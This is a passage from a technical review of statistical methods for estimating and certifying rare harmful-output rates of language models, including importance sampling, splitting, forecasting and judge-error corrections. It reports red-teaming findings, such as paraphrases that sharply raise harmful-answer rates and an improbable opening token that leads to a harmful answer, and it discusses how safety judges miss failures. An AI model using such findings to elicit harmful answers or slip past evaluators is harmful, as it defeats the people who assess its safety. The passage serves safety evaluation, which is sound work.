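Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation at every model size. The method that treats positions separately did best on the one-layer model, and the random walk did best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models. The absolute errors are probably too favourable, because Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates before scoring it, using a curve fitted to other target tokens' known rates, which an evaluator with a real model does not have.

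They still argue for more work on extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it finds examples of the failure. Their counterexample is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but one can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. So far, the independence assumption has been the main weakness. With many more samples, the two-part method improved but remained worse than importance sampling.

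### A more failure-prone version of the same model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept each prompt fixed and sampled outputs. They gave five open models, with one billion to about 14 billion parameters, the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the other four models, this share ranged from 18% to 99.5%.

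To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues drew answers from a proposal, an altered version of the same model that refuses less often, then weighted the harmful ones. A stronger alteration produces more failures but also more uneven weights. They limited the unevenness by keeping the proposal close to the original model, for example by letting the original finish answers that the altered version had begun. The later tokens then come from the original model's own distribution, so they don't affect the weight. They chose the settings on 10% of the requests and used a single proposal per model for all 313 requests.

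With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report the same accuracy as plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including estimates of rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested on two models with 20 harmless but leading questions per behaviour. The gain was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

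The comparison is less convincing at the lowest rates. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests without a failure in the reference sample. At this rate, the remaining samples give an average estimate of about 1.6 in 10,000, which is 58% too high. Close agreement with such a reference is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The comparison is more informative at one in 1,000, where the reference contains about ten failures.

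The failure rate for one wording of a request is also a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective. Some paraphrases changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 0.15%. Plain sampling can't feasibly check the lower figure, but it did confirm the general pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful paraphrases. An evaluator who wants the overall failure rate therefore has to sample many wordings as well as many outputs.

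### Rates down to one in a billion

The method of Angell and colleagues needs some failures to tune the proposal, and these may be as hard to find as the failures the evaluator wants to count. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model on a graded signal that rises as failure becomes more likely, even before any failure has occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and its strength changes during training according to how uneven the importance weights are. The signal can differ somewhat from the definition of a failure, but it should be high for all important kinds of failure, or training may make some of them less likely.

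They tested the method on events whose true rates they could calculate, such as the appearance of one particular token somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The probability of such an event is

$$p = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(t \mid y_{<\ell})\, \mathbf{1}\{t \notin y_{<\ell}\}\right]$$

where y<sub><ℓ</sub> is the text before position ℓ. The formula adds up the probability that token t appears for the first time at each position. Every ordinary output contributes to this average, even if t never appears, so Yang and colleagues could measure rates as low as one in a billion to within about 1%. This works only for events that depend on particular tokens, so it cannot replace importance sampling for harmful answers in general.

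They counted how many samples each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. They avoided the usual squared error because a few dozen repetitions can miss the rare, huge overestimates that dominate it. On GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), they tested ten events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. With 50-token outputs, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples on average, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. On Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) with 10-token outputs, the averages were about 1,400 and 135 million.

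Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use methods from statistical physics and do not train a proposal model. Starting from one complete output, they cut it at some point, generate a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to a score φ. Repeating this many times produces samples from a tilted distribution,

$$P_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda \varphi(y)}\, P(y)$$

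where λ determines how strongly the process favours unusual scores. They sample at several values of λ and combine the results. The original probabilities P(y) cancel in the combined weights, which depend only on the scores and on constants estimated from the same samples. They demonstrate the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, using scores for reading difficulty and for the probability of the text itself.

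Yang and colleagues tested this method on their token events, giving it 1.38 times the compute their own method had used, including training. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to each output differing only slightly from the last, which makes isolated groups of failures hard to reach. The comparison has two limitations. Yang and colleagues developed the competing method, and it may be harder to tell how close an output is to failure when the failure is a particular token than when it is defined by a gradual score such as reading difficulty.

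### What the proposal costs

Judging by the sample counts, importance sampling needs about 84,000 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the 50-token events on GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues report that it reduces computing about 950-fold when the training of the proposal is included. Training took 38,400 outputs for each event. This hardly matters for rates as low as these, but at higher rates training can take more work than plain sampling does in total. The next table shows this for events in which three given words must appear in order within ten tokens.

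| Rate | Plain samples | Proposal samples | Saving in samples | Saving in computing, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 386 | 1,156 | 96 | 12-fold | 0.02-fold |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113-fold | 0.4-fold |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |

*Results of Yang and colleagues on GPT-2 Small. A value below 1 means that plain sampling is cheaper.*

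In every row, building and using a proposal takes about as much computing as 68,000 plain samples, which is the number of plain samples divided by the saving in computing. The plain sample counts follow the rule of three, 3/p, because 95% of the estimates have to be within a factor of ten, and an estimate of zero can't be.

For this loose standard of accuracy, training is worthwhile only when the failure rate is below about one in 23,000. An evaluator who wants a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100/p plain samples, so the same amount of training is worthwhile at rates below about one in 680. In the earlier example, where the rate is one in 10,000, the saving falls from 10,000-fold to about 15-fold once training is counted.

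The evaluator can spread the work of preparing a proposal over several estimates. Angell and colleagues used one proposal for all 313 requests to a model, and it required tuning but no training. Their sample counts of 500 or 1,000 per request exclude the tuning. The weights require further computation, because the original model has to process every output that the proposal generates.

The number of labels does not fall as much as the number of final samples, because the training procedure of Yang and colleagues also checks each of its 38,400 outputs for a failure, to monitor the weights. An automatic judge can do this cheaply. With human judges, this check alone would require more labels than plain sampling does for the two most common events in the table.

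### Splitting

Splitting needs no proposal model. It reaches a rare failure through a series of more likely steps. Suppose one sample in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, with failure as the fourth level. The failure rate is then 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in 10,000. At each level, the evaluator keeps the samples that reached it, copies them, continues the copies at random, and estimates the probability of reaching the next level. The product of the four estimates is the estimated failure rate.

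If the estimates are independent and each uses N samples, the relative variance of the product is about

$$4 \cdot \frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,N} = \frac{36}{N}$$

A relative standard error of 10% requires an N of 3,600, or 14,400 samples in total instead of a million. Real savings are smaller, since copies of the same sample tend to develop similarly and a warning level may poorly predict what happens later.

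Wu and Hilton name Webb and colleagues (2019) as the precedent for neural networks. That paper used adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets the levels during the run, to estimate how often image classifiers fail. Copies of an image are easy to vary because a small random change leaves the image similar. Text does not have this property, but a language model writes one token at a time, so an evaluator can copy an unfinished output and let the model continue each copy differently.

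Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this with a method that researchers in molecular simulation have used since 1996. It starts with N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats three steps until the outputs are complete:

1. The original model extends every output by a few tokens.
2. The method groups outputs that seem to have a similar chance of ending in a failure.
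3. It gives each group about the same number of places. It fills them by drawing from the group's outputs in proportion to their weights, then divides the group's total weight equally among the copies.

At the end, the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed outputs.

Suppose that 1% of unfinished outputs look dangerous, and 1% of those end in a failure, so the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. Of 1,000 unfinished outputs, about 990 look harmless and 10 look dangerous. The method reduces the harmless group to 500 and copies the dangerous outputs until there are 500, giving each dangerous copy a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. About five of the dangerous copies fail, and their weights add up to 0.0001. The relative standard error is about 56%, compared with 316% for 1,000 plain samples. Plain sampling would need about 32,000 samples to match the 56% error.

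The estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups. Let h<sub>i</sub> be the probability that unfinished output i will end in a failure. If group b has total weight W<sub>b</sub> and receives n<sub>b</sub> places, its expected contribution after copying is

$$n_b \cdot \frac{W_b}{n_b} \sum_{i \in b} \frac{w_i}{W_b}\, h_i = \sum_{i \in b} w_i h_i$$

which is the same as before. Letting the model continue an output doesn't change its expected chance of failure either, so the expected total stays at p from the first token to the last. Bad groups only increase the variance. Copying adds W<sub>b</sub>²/n<sub>b</sub> times the variance of h<sub>i</sub> within the group, so the ideal groups contain outputs with equal chances of failure.

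Early in an answer there is often nothing for the judge to score, so Liu and colleagues first group unfinished outputs by similar internal activations and switch to the judge's score later. They tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The rate of toxic continuations for one prompt, estimated from a million plain samples, was 1.24 in 100,000. Each method used 14,336 samples per run, and the table gives the spread of the estimates over 40 runs. The table's savings for the two proposal methods are calculated from their spreads using the paper's formula.

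| Method | Standard deviation, per 100,000 | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score (best version) | 2.0 | 2.2-fold |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 4.8 | 0.4-fold |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 7.0 | 0.2-fold |
| Proposal method of Angell and colleagues | 3.7 | 0.6-fold |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a trained proposal method | 4.3 | 0.5-fold |

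Only the versions that used activations did better than plain sampling, and only modestly. Liu and colleagues' main table shows three of these versions, selected from a larger number, with savings of 1.0- to 2.2-fold. At 2.2-fold, reaching a relative standard error of 10% would still take about 3.7 million samples. They also report relative errors as low as 1% for the average estimate, but the reference rate is based on only about 13 failures and itself has a relative standard error of 28%. The proposal methods did poorly in these tests, which were run by the developers of a competing method, whereas Angell and colleagues found 10- to 20-fold savings on larger models.

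Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference rates than the two proposal methods did in the three categories of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B that Liu and colleagues report in their main text. These failures were not very rare, with rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. In the two more common categories, the estimates from 1,024 samples varied by 0.52 and 0.76 percentage points between runs, while plain samples of that size would have standard errors of about 0.50 and 0.60 points. In the rarest category, the spread was less than half that of plain sampling. The spreads are uncertain because each method was run only five times.

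Weighted Ensemble needs less access to the model than importance sampling over outputs. It doesn't use token probabilities, because the weights depend only on how often the method copies each output. An evaluator who cannot see the activations can group outputs by the judge's score alone, which loses some accuracy, but must still be able to restart the model from an unfinished output. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Weighted Ensemble also took less time than the proposal methods on similar hardware, because it didn't have to build a proposal.

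The Weighted Ensemble samples also remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure and judged the stored outputs again. The change raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. Estimates from the Weighted Ensemble samples differed from the new rate by 1% to 14%. The proposal methods, built for the old definition, rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures, and their estimates were about 60% too low.

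## When a rare-failure estimate supports an upper bound

A proposal can miss some kinds of failure without anyone suspecting it, even when the definition of a failure has not changed. This matters because a certificate needs an upper bound on the failure rate. Importance sampling estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be far too low and still appear precise.

### Failures that the proposal almost never draws

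Suppose a model gives harmful answers in two languages, and the evaluator builds the proposal from English examples only.

| Kind of failure | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| French | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |

In 1,000 samples from the proposal, the evaluator sees about 500 English failures and estimates a failure rate of 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.01%, which is half the true rate of 0.02%. The estimated standard error is only about 3% of the estimate, so the usual 95% upper bound is 0.0105%. With a threshold of 0.015%, the evaluator would wrongly certify the model 99.9% of the time, although alpha is 5%.

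The estimate is still unbiased. About one run in a thousand contains a French failure, and its weight of 100 raises that run's estimate to about 10%. These rare overestimates bring the average across runs up to 0.02%, but an evaluator who does a single run will almost never see one.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and warn that training a proposal to fail more often can concentrate it on a few easily found failures. They measure accuracy by how many orders of magnitude separate the estimates from the true rate in 95% of repeated runs. In this example that error would be only about 0.3, because nearly all the estimates are about half the true rate, but an underestimate of that size can decide whether a model is certified.

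### Why the sample cannot vouch for itself

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derived how many samples an accurate estimate needs. For a rare failure, the number is roughly e<sup>D</sup>, where

$$D = \sum_{y:\,J(y)=1} \frac{P(y)}{p}\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{p\,Q(y)}$$

is the relative entropy between the model's real failures and the proposal. Samples well above this number are enough and samples well below it are not, provided that the logarithm in the formula is similar for most failures. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between the two bounds with a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

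In the example, the logarithm is 0 for English failures and 13.1 for French ones. Their average, D, is 6.6, and e<sup>D</sup> is about 700. The evaluator drew 1,000 samples and still missed half of the failure probability, because the two values are too far apart for the average to be informative. The evaluator also could not have calculated D without knowing about the French failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this difficulty, noting that people use importance sampling precisely because they do not understand the target distribution well enough.

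A common substitute is to estimate the variance from the samples and stop when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is flawed in principle. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for good and bad proposals, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance. This size is extremely large in the proof, but they also give a practical example with binomial distributions in which the estimated error stays small while the true error is large.

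They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, and suggest a limit of 1%. This catches many cases in which a few samples dominate the estimate. It would not catch the missing French failures, because the 500 English failures have equal weights and each contributes 0.2% of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which half of the target probability lies on one point that the proposal rarely draws.

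### Mixing in samples from the original model

The evaluator can limit the damage by drawing some of the samples from the original model. Before each output, a random draw selects the original model with probability a and the proposal otherwise. The selected model then writes the whole output. The weight now has a ceiling:

$$\frac{P(y)}{a\,P(y) + (1-a)\,Q(y)} \le \frac{1}{a}$$

With a = 0.5, a French failure has a weight of about 2 instead of 100.

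Each sample now contributes a number between 0 and 1/a, with an average of p. Multiplying these numbers by a puts them between 0 and 1, so the betting method for graded scores gives a valid upper bound. After 1,000 samples with a = 0.5 and no French failure, this bound is about 0.6%, almost sixty times the 0.0105% from the usual formula. It is higher because 1,000 samples provide little evidence about failures that the proposal cannot sample.

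Angell and colleagues also mix the original model into their proposal, but at every token. This makes every output of the original model possible and reduces the variance in practice. However, it does not give a useful ceiling on the weights. If the original model has a share b of each token's probability, the weight of an output with T tokens can be as high as (1/b)<sup>T</sup>, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> for b = 0.5 and 100 tokens. Their method can also switch entirely to the original model after the first few tokens, which lowers the ceiling. With a switch after ten tokens, the ceiling is 1,024, but certifying a threshold of 0.01% from a clean run would still take about 31 million samples.

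Mixing whole outputs has a cost too. Consider a model that fails at a rate of exactly p0, but only in ways that the proposal never draws. Each sample from the mixture then shows a failure with probability ap0. If the evaluator certifies after n samples without a failure, the error stays within alpha only if

$$(1-ap_0)^n \le \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-ap_0)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{ap_0}$$

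For a = 0.5, a p0 of 0.01% and 95% confidence, this is about 60,000 samples, twice the zero-failure minimum for plain sampling. Only the half drawn from the original model provides evidence about such failures. For a model that never fails, the samples from the proposal only add to the query count.

Mixing can save samples when the model has some known failures and its failure rate is close to the threshold. Suppose the rate is 0.005%, all of it in English, and p0 is 0.01%. By the lower bound for sequential tests, plain sampling needs at least 195,000 samples on average, because random variation in the number of English failures makes it hard to tell whether the rate is below p0. The proposal measures the English rate almost exactly, so the evaluator only needs samples from the original model to rule out unseen failures at a rate of another 0.005%. That takes about 60,000 samples, or about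 67,000 in total with a = 0.9, if no unseen kind of failure turns up. This method needs no assumption about coverage, but it still takes more than the minimum of 29,956 samples.

### What an assumption about coverage is worth

To get below the minimum, the evaluator has to assume that the proposal covers the failures. For example, suppose every possible failure is at least 100 times as likely under the proposal as under the original model. A model with a failure rate of 0.01% would then fail in at least 1% of the proposal's samples. It would take 299 clean samples from the proposal to rule out that failure rate, about 99% fewer than without the assumption. If the assumption holds for only 95% of the failure probability, the number rises to 314.

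One way to test it is to collect failures from other sources, such as human testers or user reports, and calculate each one's probability under both models. This takes no new sampling. A single harmful answer in French would expose the problem in the example. But passing this test is weak evidence, because the testers may have missed the same failures that the proposal fails to sample.

A statistical test requires failures drawn from the original model. If 59 of them all meet the condition, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the condition holds for at least 95% of the failure probability. At a failure rate of 0.01%, collecting 59 failures takes about 590,000 plain samples, 20 times as many as the certificate would need without the proposal. The test is practical only on a model that fails more often, such as an earlier version, and the evaluator must then assume that the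 proposal covers the new model's failures equally well.

Engineers who simulate physical systems face the same problem. Arief and Bai (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that importance sampling can dangerously underestimate the risk of such systems without any diagnostic detecting it. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), an earlier version of this work, asks for a one-sided guarantee:

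$$\Pr\left(\hat{p} < (1-\varepsilon)\,p\right) \le \delta$$

The estimate can exceed the true failure rate p, but the probability that it falls short by more than a fraction ε must be at most δ. The required number of samples should grow roughly with ln(1/p) instead of 1/p. The method first uses simulated cases to train a neural network to identify a set of dangerous cases. If this set contains every real failure, its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. The method then estimates that probability using importance sampling designed for the learned set.

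The guarantee holds only if the set contains every failure, and we cannot establish this from a finite number of simulations without knowing something about how failures are arranged. In driving, we may have such knowledge. If a car cannot stop in time with a gap of 20 metres, it cannot with 10 metres either. Text has no comparable ordering, since changing one word can turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one or the reverse.

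### Lower bounds do not need coverage

Overlooked failures can only add to the failure rate, so they cannot invalidate a lower bound. In the example with two languages, a betting method can rule out low failure rates even without a ceiling on the weights, because an unexpectedly large weight only increases the evaluator's wealth. With well-chosen bets, 1,000 samples from the proposal give a valid lower bound of about 0.009%, even though the evaluator knows nothing about the French failures. Such a bound can justify rejecting a model but not certifying it.

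Nazeri and colleagues compute lower bounds on the failure probability with no statistical uncertainty. For a fixed prompt, they treat all possible outputs as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial output is the product of the token probabilities along its path. They define failure so that a harmful beginning makes every continuation harmful, so once the judge flags a partial output, they add its whole probability to the bound and stop exploring that branch. The flagged branches do not overlap, so their total probability cannot exceed the true failure probability.

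The tree is far too large to search completely, so the search must be selective. Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful answers to the prompt and over 64 harmless ones, then take the difference as a direction associated with harmful answers. The search favours partial outputs that are probable and whose activations are similar to this direction. Half of the budget goes to this exploration, and the other half to completing the most promising outputs with their most probable tokens. If the guidance is poor, the lower bound is smaller but still valid. Unlike BEAVER, the method looks only for failures, so it gives no upper bound.

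The table shows some of their results at temperature 1.0, with the model sampling from its ten most probable tokens. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens.

| Model and request | Failures in plain samples | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0% | 0% to 26.4% | 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0% | 0% to 5.2% | 4 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |
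| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to rob a bank | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10<sup>-16</sup> |

The tree gives a positive bound where sampling found no failures, but the comparison favours the tree, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 to 70 sampled answers. Where failures were common, the tree's bound was millions of times too low, because it adds up the probabilities of only a few specific harmful answers. Each exact wording is extremely improbable, even when harmful answers are common. The highest bound across the seven experiments was about 1.3 in a million.

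Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the harmful answers they found show that a model cannot be certified as safe. This is true if safe means that a failure is impossible. But a certificate with a threshold of 1% is compatible with any lower bound below 1%, including 10<sup>-14</sup>. The search is probably more useful for finding failures to repair. In one experiment, it found an improbable opening token after which the model gave a harmful answer. Plain sampling would hardly ever reveal such a failure.

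### Scoring estimators that sometimes return zero

The size of an overlooked failure is unknown, but one might at least measure how often an estimator is too low on events with known rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the answer depends heavily on the scoring rule. They used the small transformers and single-token events of Wu and Hilton, whose scores involved the logarithm or reciprocal of the estimate and broke down when an estimator returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore had to rescale the estimates, which hid the most dangerous kind of error, an estimate of zero for a failure that can occur.

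Parulekar and Liu instead score the original estimates with the loss

$$\int_{p}^{\hat{p}} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{c}}\,dt$$

where p is the true rate and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. A further weight makes the same relative error count about equally at different failure rates. The exponent c determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At c = 1.5, being ten times too low costs as much as being ten times too high. At c = 2 it costs about five times as much, and at c = 3 a hundred times. They suggest values of 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

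Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. Extrapolation from two independent parts of the activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also tested a new splitting method, which starts from ordinary activations and moves them step by step towards those that produce the target token. At c = 1.5, splitting was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. At c = 2, extrapolation did best, because its overestimates were penalized less than the occasional large underestimates from splitting. The ranking of the methods did not depend much on ε, which they varied over four orders of magnitude.

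The splitting method sometimes failed severely, which is not visible in the averages. With prompts of hexadecimal characters and c = 1.5, its loss was 35 on the one-layer model and 273 on the two-layer model, compared with 53 and 66 for extrapolation. Parulekar and Liu attribute the worst underestimates to fitting the activations with a distribution whose tails had the wrong shape.

For a certificate, an estimator that tends to overestimate is safer, but the tendency isn't guaranteed. It comes from an independence assumption that happened to bias the estimates upward in these small models. Even a scoring rule with a large c doesn't require an upper bound. At c = 2, for instance, an evaluator who is unsure of the true rate minimises the expected loss by reporting its average, no matter how likely the true rate is to be higher. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risks,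 not as a formal certification method.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Another approach uses the results on a small set of prompts to predict what would happen on a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the failure probability q(x) of each prompt, then study how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. They convert each probability to a score,

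$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln q(x))$$

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this pattern for many distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two points, -ln q, where q is the failure probability, falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast failure probability is about 0.6% for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and about 2% for the most dangerous of 100,000.

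To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts used for the forecast, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

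The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, but a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller experiment that counted useful harmful answers among repeated samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. This experiment included only substances for which the highest probability among 100 prompts was below 50%. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability in the larger set would exceed 50%.

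The estimate needs fewer queries because it assumes that the straight line continues. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, while the other prompts are harmless. The ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not reveal this. Without an assumption about the tail, 1,000 prompts with failure probabilities below some level show only that, with 95% confidence, no more than 0.3% of all prompts exceed that level. The model might fail every time on those 0.3%, so even knowing q(x) exactly for every tested prompt does not lower the minimum number of prompts. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

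Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast without fitting a line. From their importance sampling estimates they calculate F(τ), the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ. The probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

They split 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests at random and used 30% to make the forecast, which closely matched the results on the other 70%. But each request had 25 paraphrases, so a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups. Entirely new requests would be a harder test. The formula also cannot predict anything worse than the worst prompt already tested. Above that level F(τ) is 1, so the forecast risk is zero for any number of new prompts.

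## Judge errors, dependent queries and changing models

The query counts so far assume that the judge labels every output correctly, that the evaluator draws prompts independently, and that the model stays the same after the test. Extra queries make up for some violations of these assumptions but not others.

### False alarms and missed failures

As with the classifier in the section on cheap predictions, let s be the share of failures that the judge flags and f the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags outputs at the rate

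$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a model fails 0.05% of the time, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs. The judge then flags about 0.55% of all outputs. An evaluator who counts flags as failures can't certify that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because more queries only make the estimate of the 0.55% more precise.

False alarms cost a good model its certificate, while missed failures let bad models pass. If the judge misses 30% of failures, a model at the 0.1% threshold shows a failure on only 0.07% of queries. It gets through 2,995 queries without a flag 12% of the time instead of 5%. To bring this back to 5%, the evaluator needs a longer clean run:

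$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1 - s\,p_0)} \approx 4{,}280$$

Judges in published tests make errors well above these rates. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), an automatic judge disagreed with safety experts on 36 of 270 responses, missing 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagging 10 harmless ones. The paper reports error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, which are shares of all 270 responses. The judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, the judge missed only 3 of 186 harmful outputs but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones.

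Simple judges can be much worse. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) also tested a program that searches for fixed strings of text. The program labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, so finding no unsafe responses with such a judge is very weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

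If the evaluator knows s and f, the formula for r gives the true failure rate, p = (r - f)/(s - f). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, apply it to certification by comparing the flag rate with a shifted threshold:

$$p_0' = f + (s-f)\,p_0$$

In the example with false alarms, the shifted threshold is 0.60%, so the evaluator has to distinguish a flag rate of 0.55% from one of 0.60%. With both error probabilities at 5%, this takes about 250,000 judged outputs. With a perfect judge, the test would take about 31,400 outputs and allow up to 22 failures.

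The evaluator also has to measure s and f, using outputs that people have labelled. With N judged outputs, m<sub>1</sub> labelled failures and m<sub>0</sub> labelled acceptable outputs, the variance that Feng and colleagues allow for is

$$\frac{p_0'(1-p_0')}{N} + p_0^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-p_0)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}$$

The last term dominates when failures are rare. In the example, people would have to label about 217,000 acceptable outputs to measure f precisely enough, even with unlimited judged outputs. Without the judge, they could certify the model directly with 31,400 labels.

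Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same labels on the model's outputs directly. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs must be more than 85.4% accurate at a failure rate of 50%, 99.0% at 1%, and 99.9% at 0.1%. At low rates, the judge has to make errors less often than the model fails. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers, was accurate enough, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The corrected 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

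Feng and colleagues' main example uses a threshold of 25% and 100 human labels. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 labels would include only about one failure, far too few to estimate s. Their guarantee relies on normal approximations. They acknowledge that these may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased even if the labelled sample and the model under test have different failure rates, as long as s and f are the same in both. The evaluator can therefore collect failures elsewhere, which is impossible with standard prediction-powered inference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes reusing one labelled sample for several models under the same condition. But the condition may not hold, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one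 model's outputs become less reliable on another's.

### Letting people check only the flagged outputs

Labeling only the flagged outputs by hand, as with that classifier, also removes false alarms, so the evaluator no longer has to estimate f. In the example, the judge flags about 170 of 31,400 outputs. People check these, and the evaluator certifies the model if at most 22 are real failures. This takes about 170 labels instead of the 217,000 needed for the statistical correction.

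The judge can still miss failures, so the evaluator needs a lower bound on s. In the *SARSteer* comparison, the judge missed 3 of 186 failures, which gives 99% confidence that it misses at most 5.3%. This bound uses 1 percentage point of the 5% error level and leaves 4 for the test. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% then takes about 3,400 outputs with no failures found. At that judge's false-alarm rate, people would check about 470 of them. Adding the 500 labels from the comparison gives about 970, roughly a third of the 2,995 labels needed without a judge.

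Here too, the catch rate may not carry over to the new model. The harmful responses that the judge missed in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* were subtle, and a carefully trained model's remaining failures may be mostly subtle.

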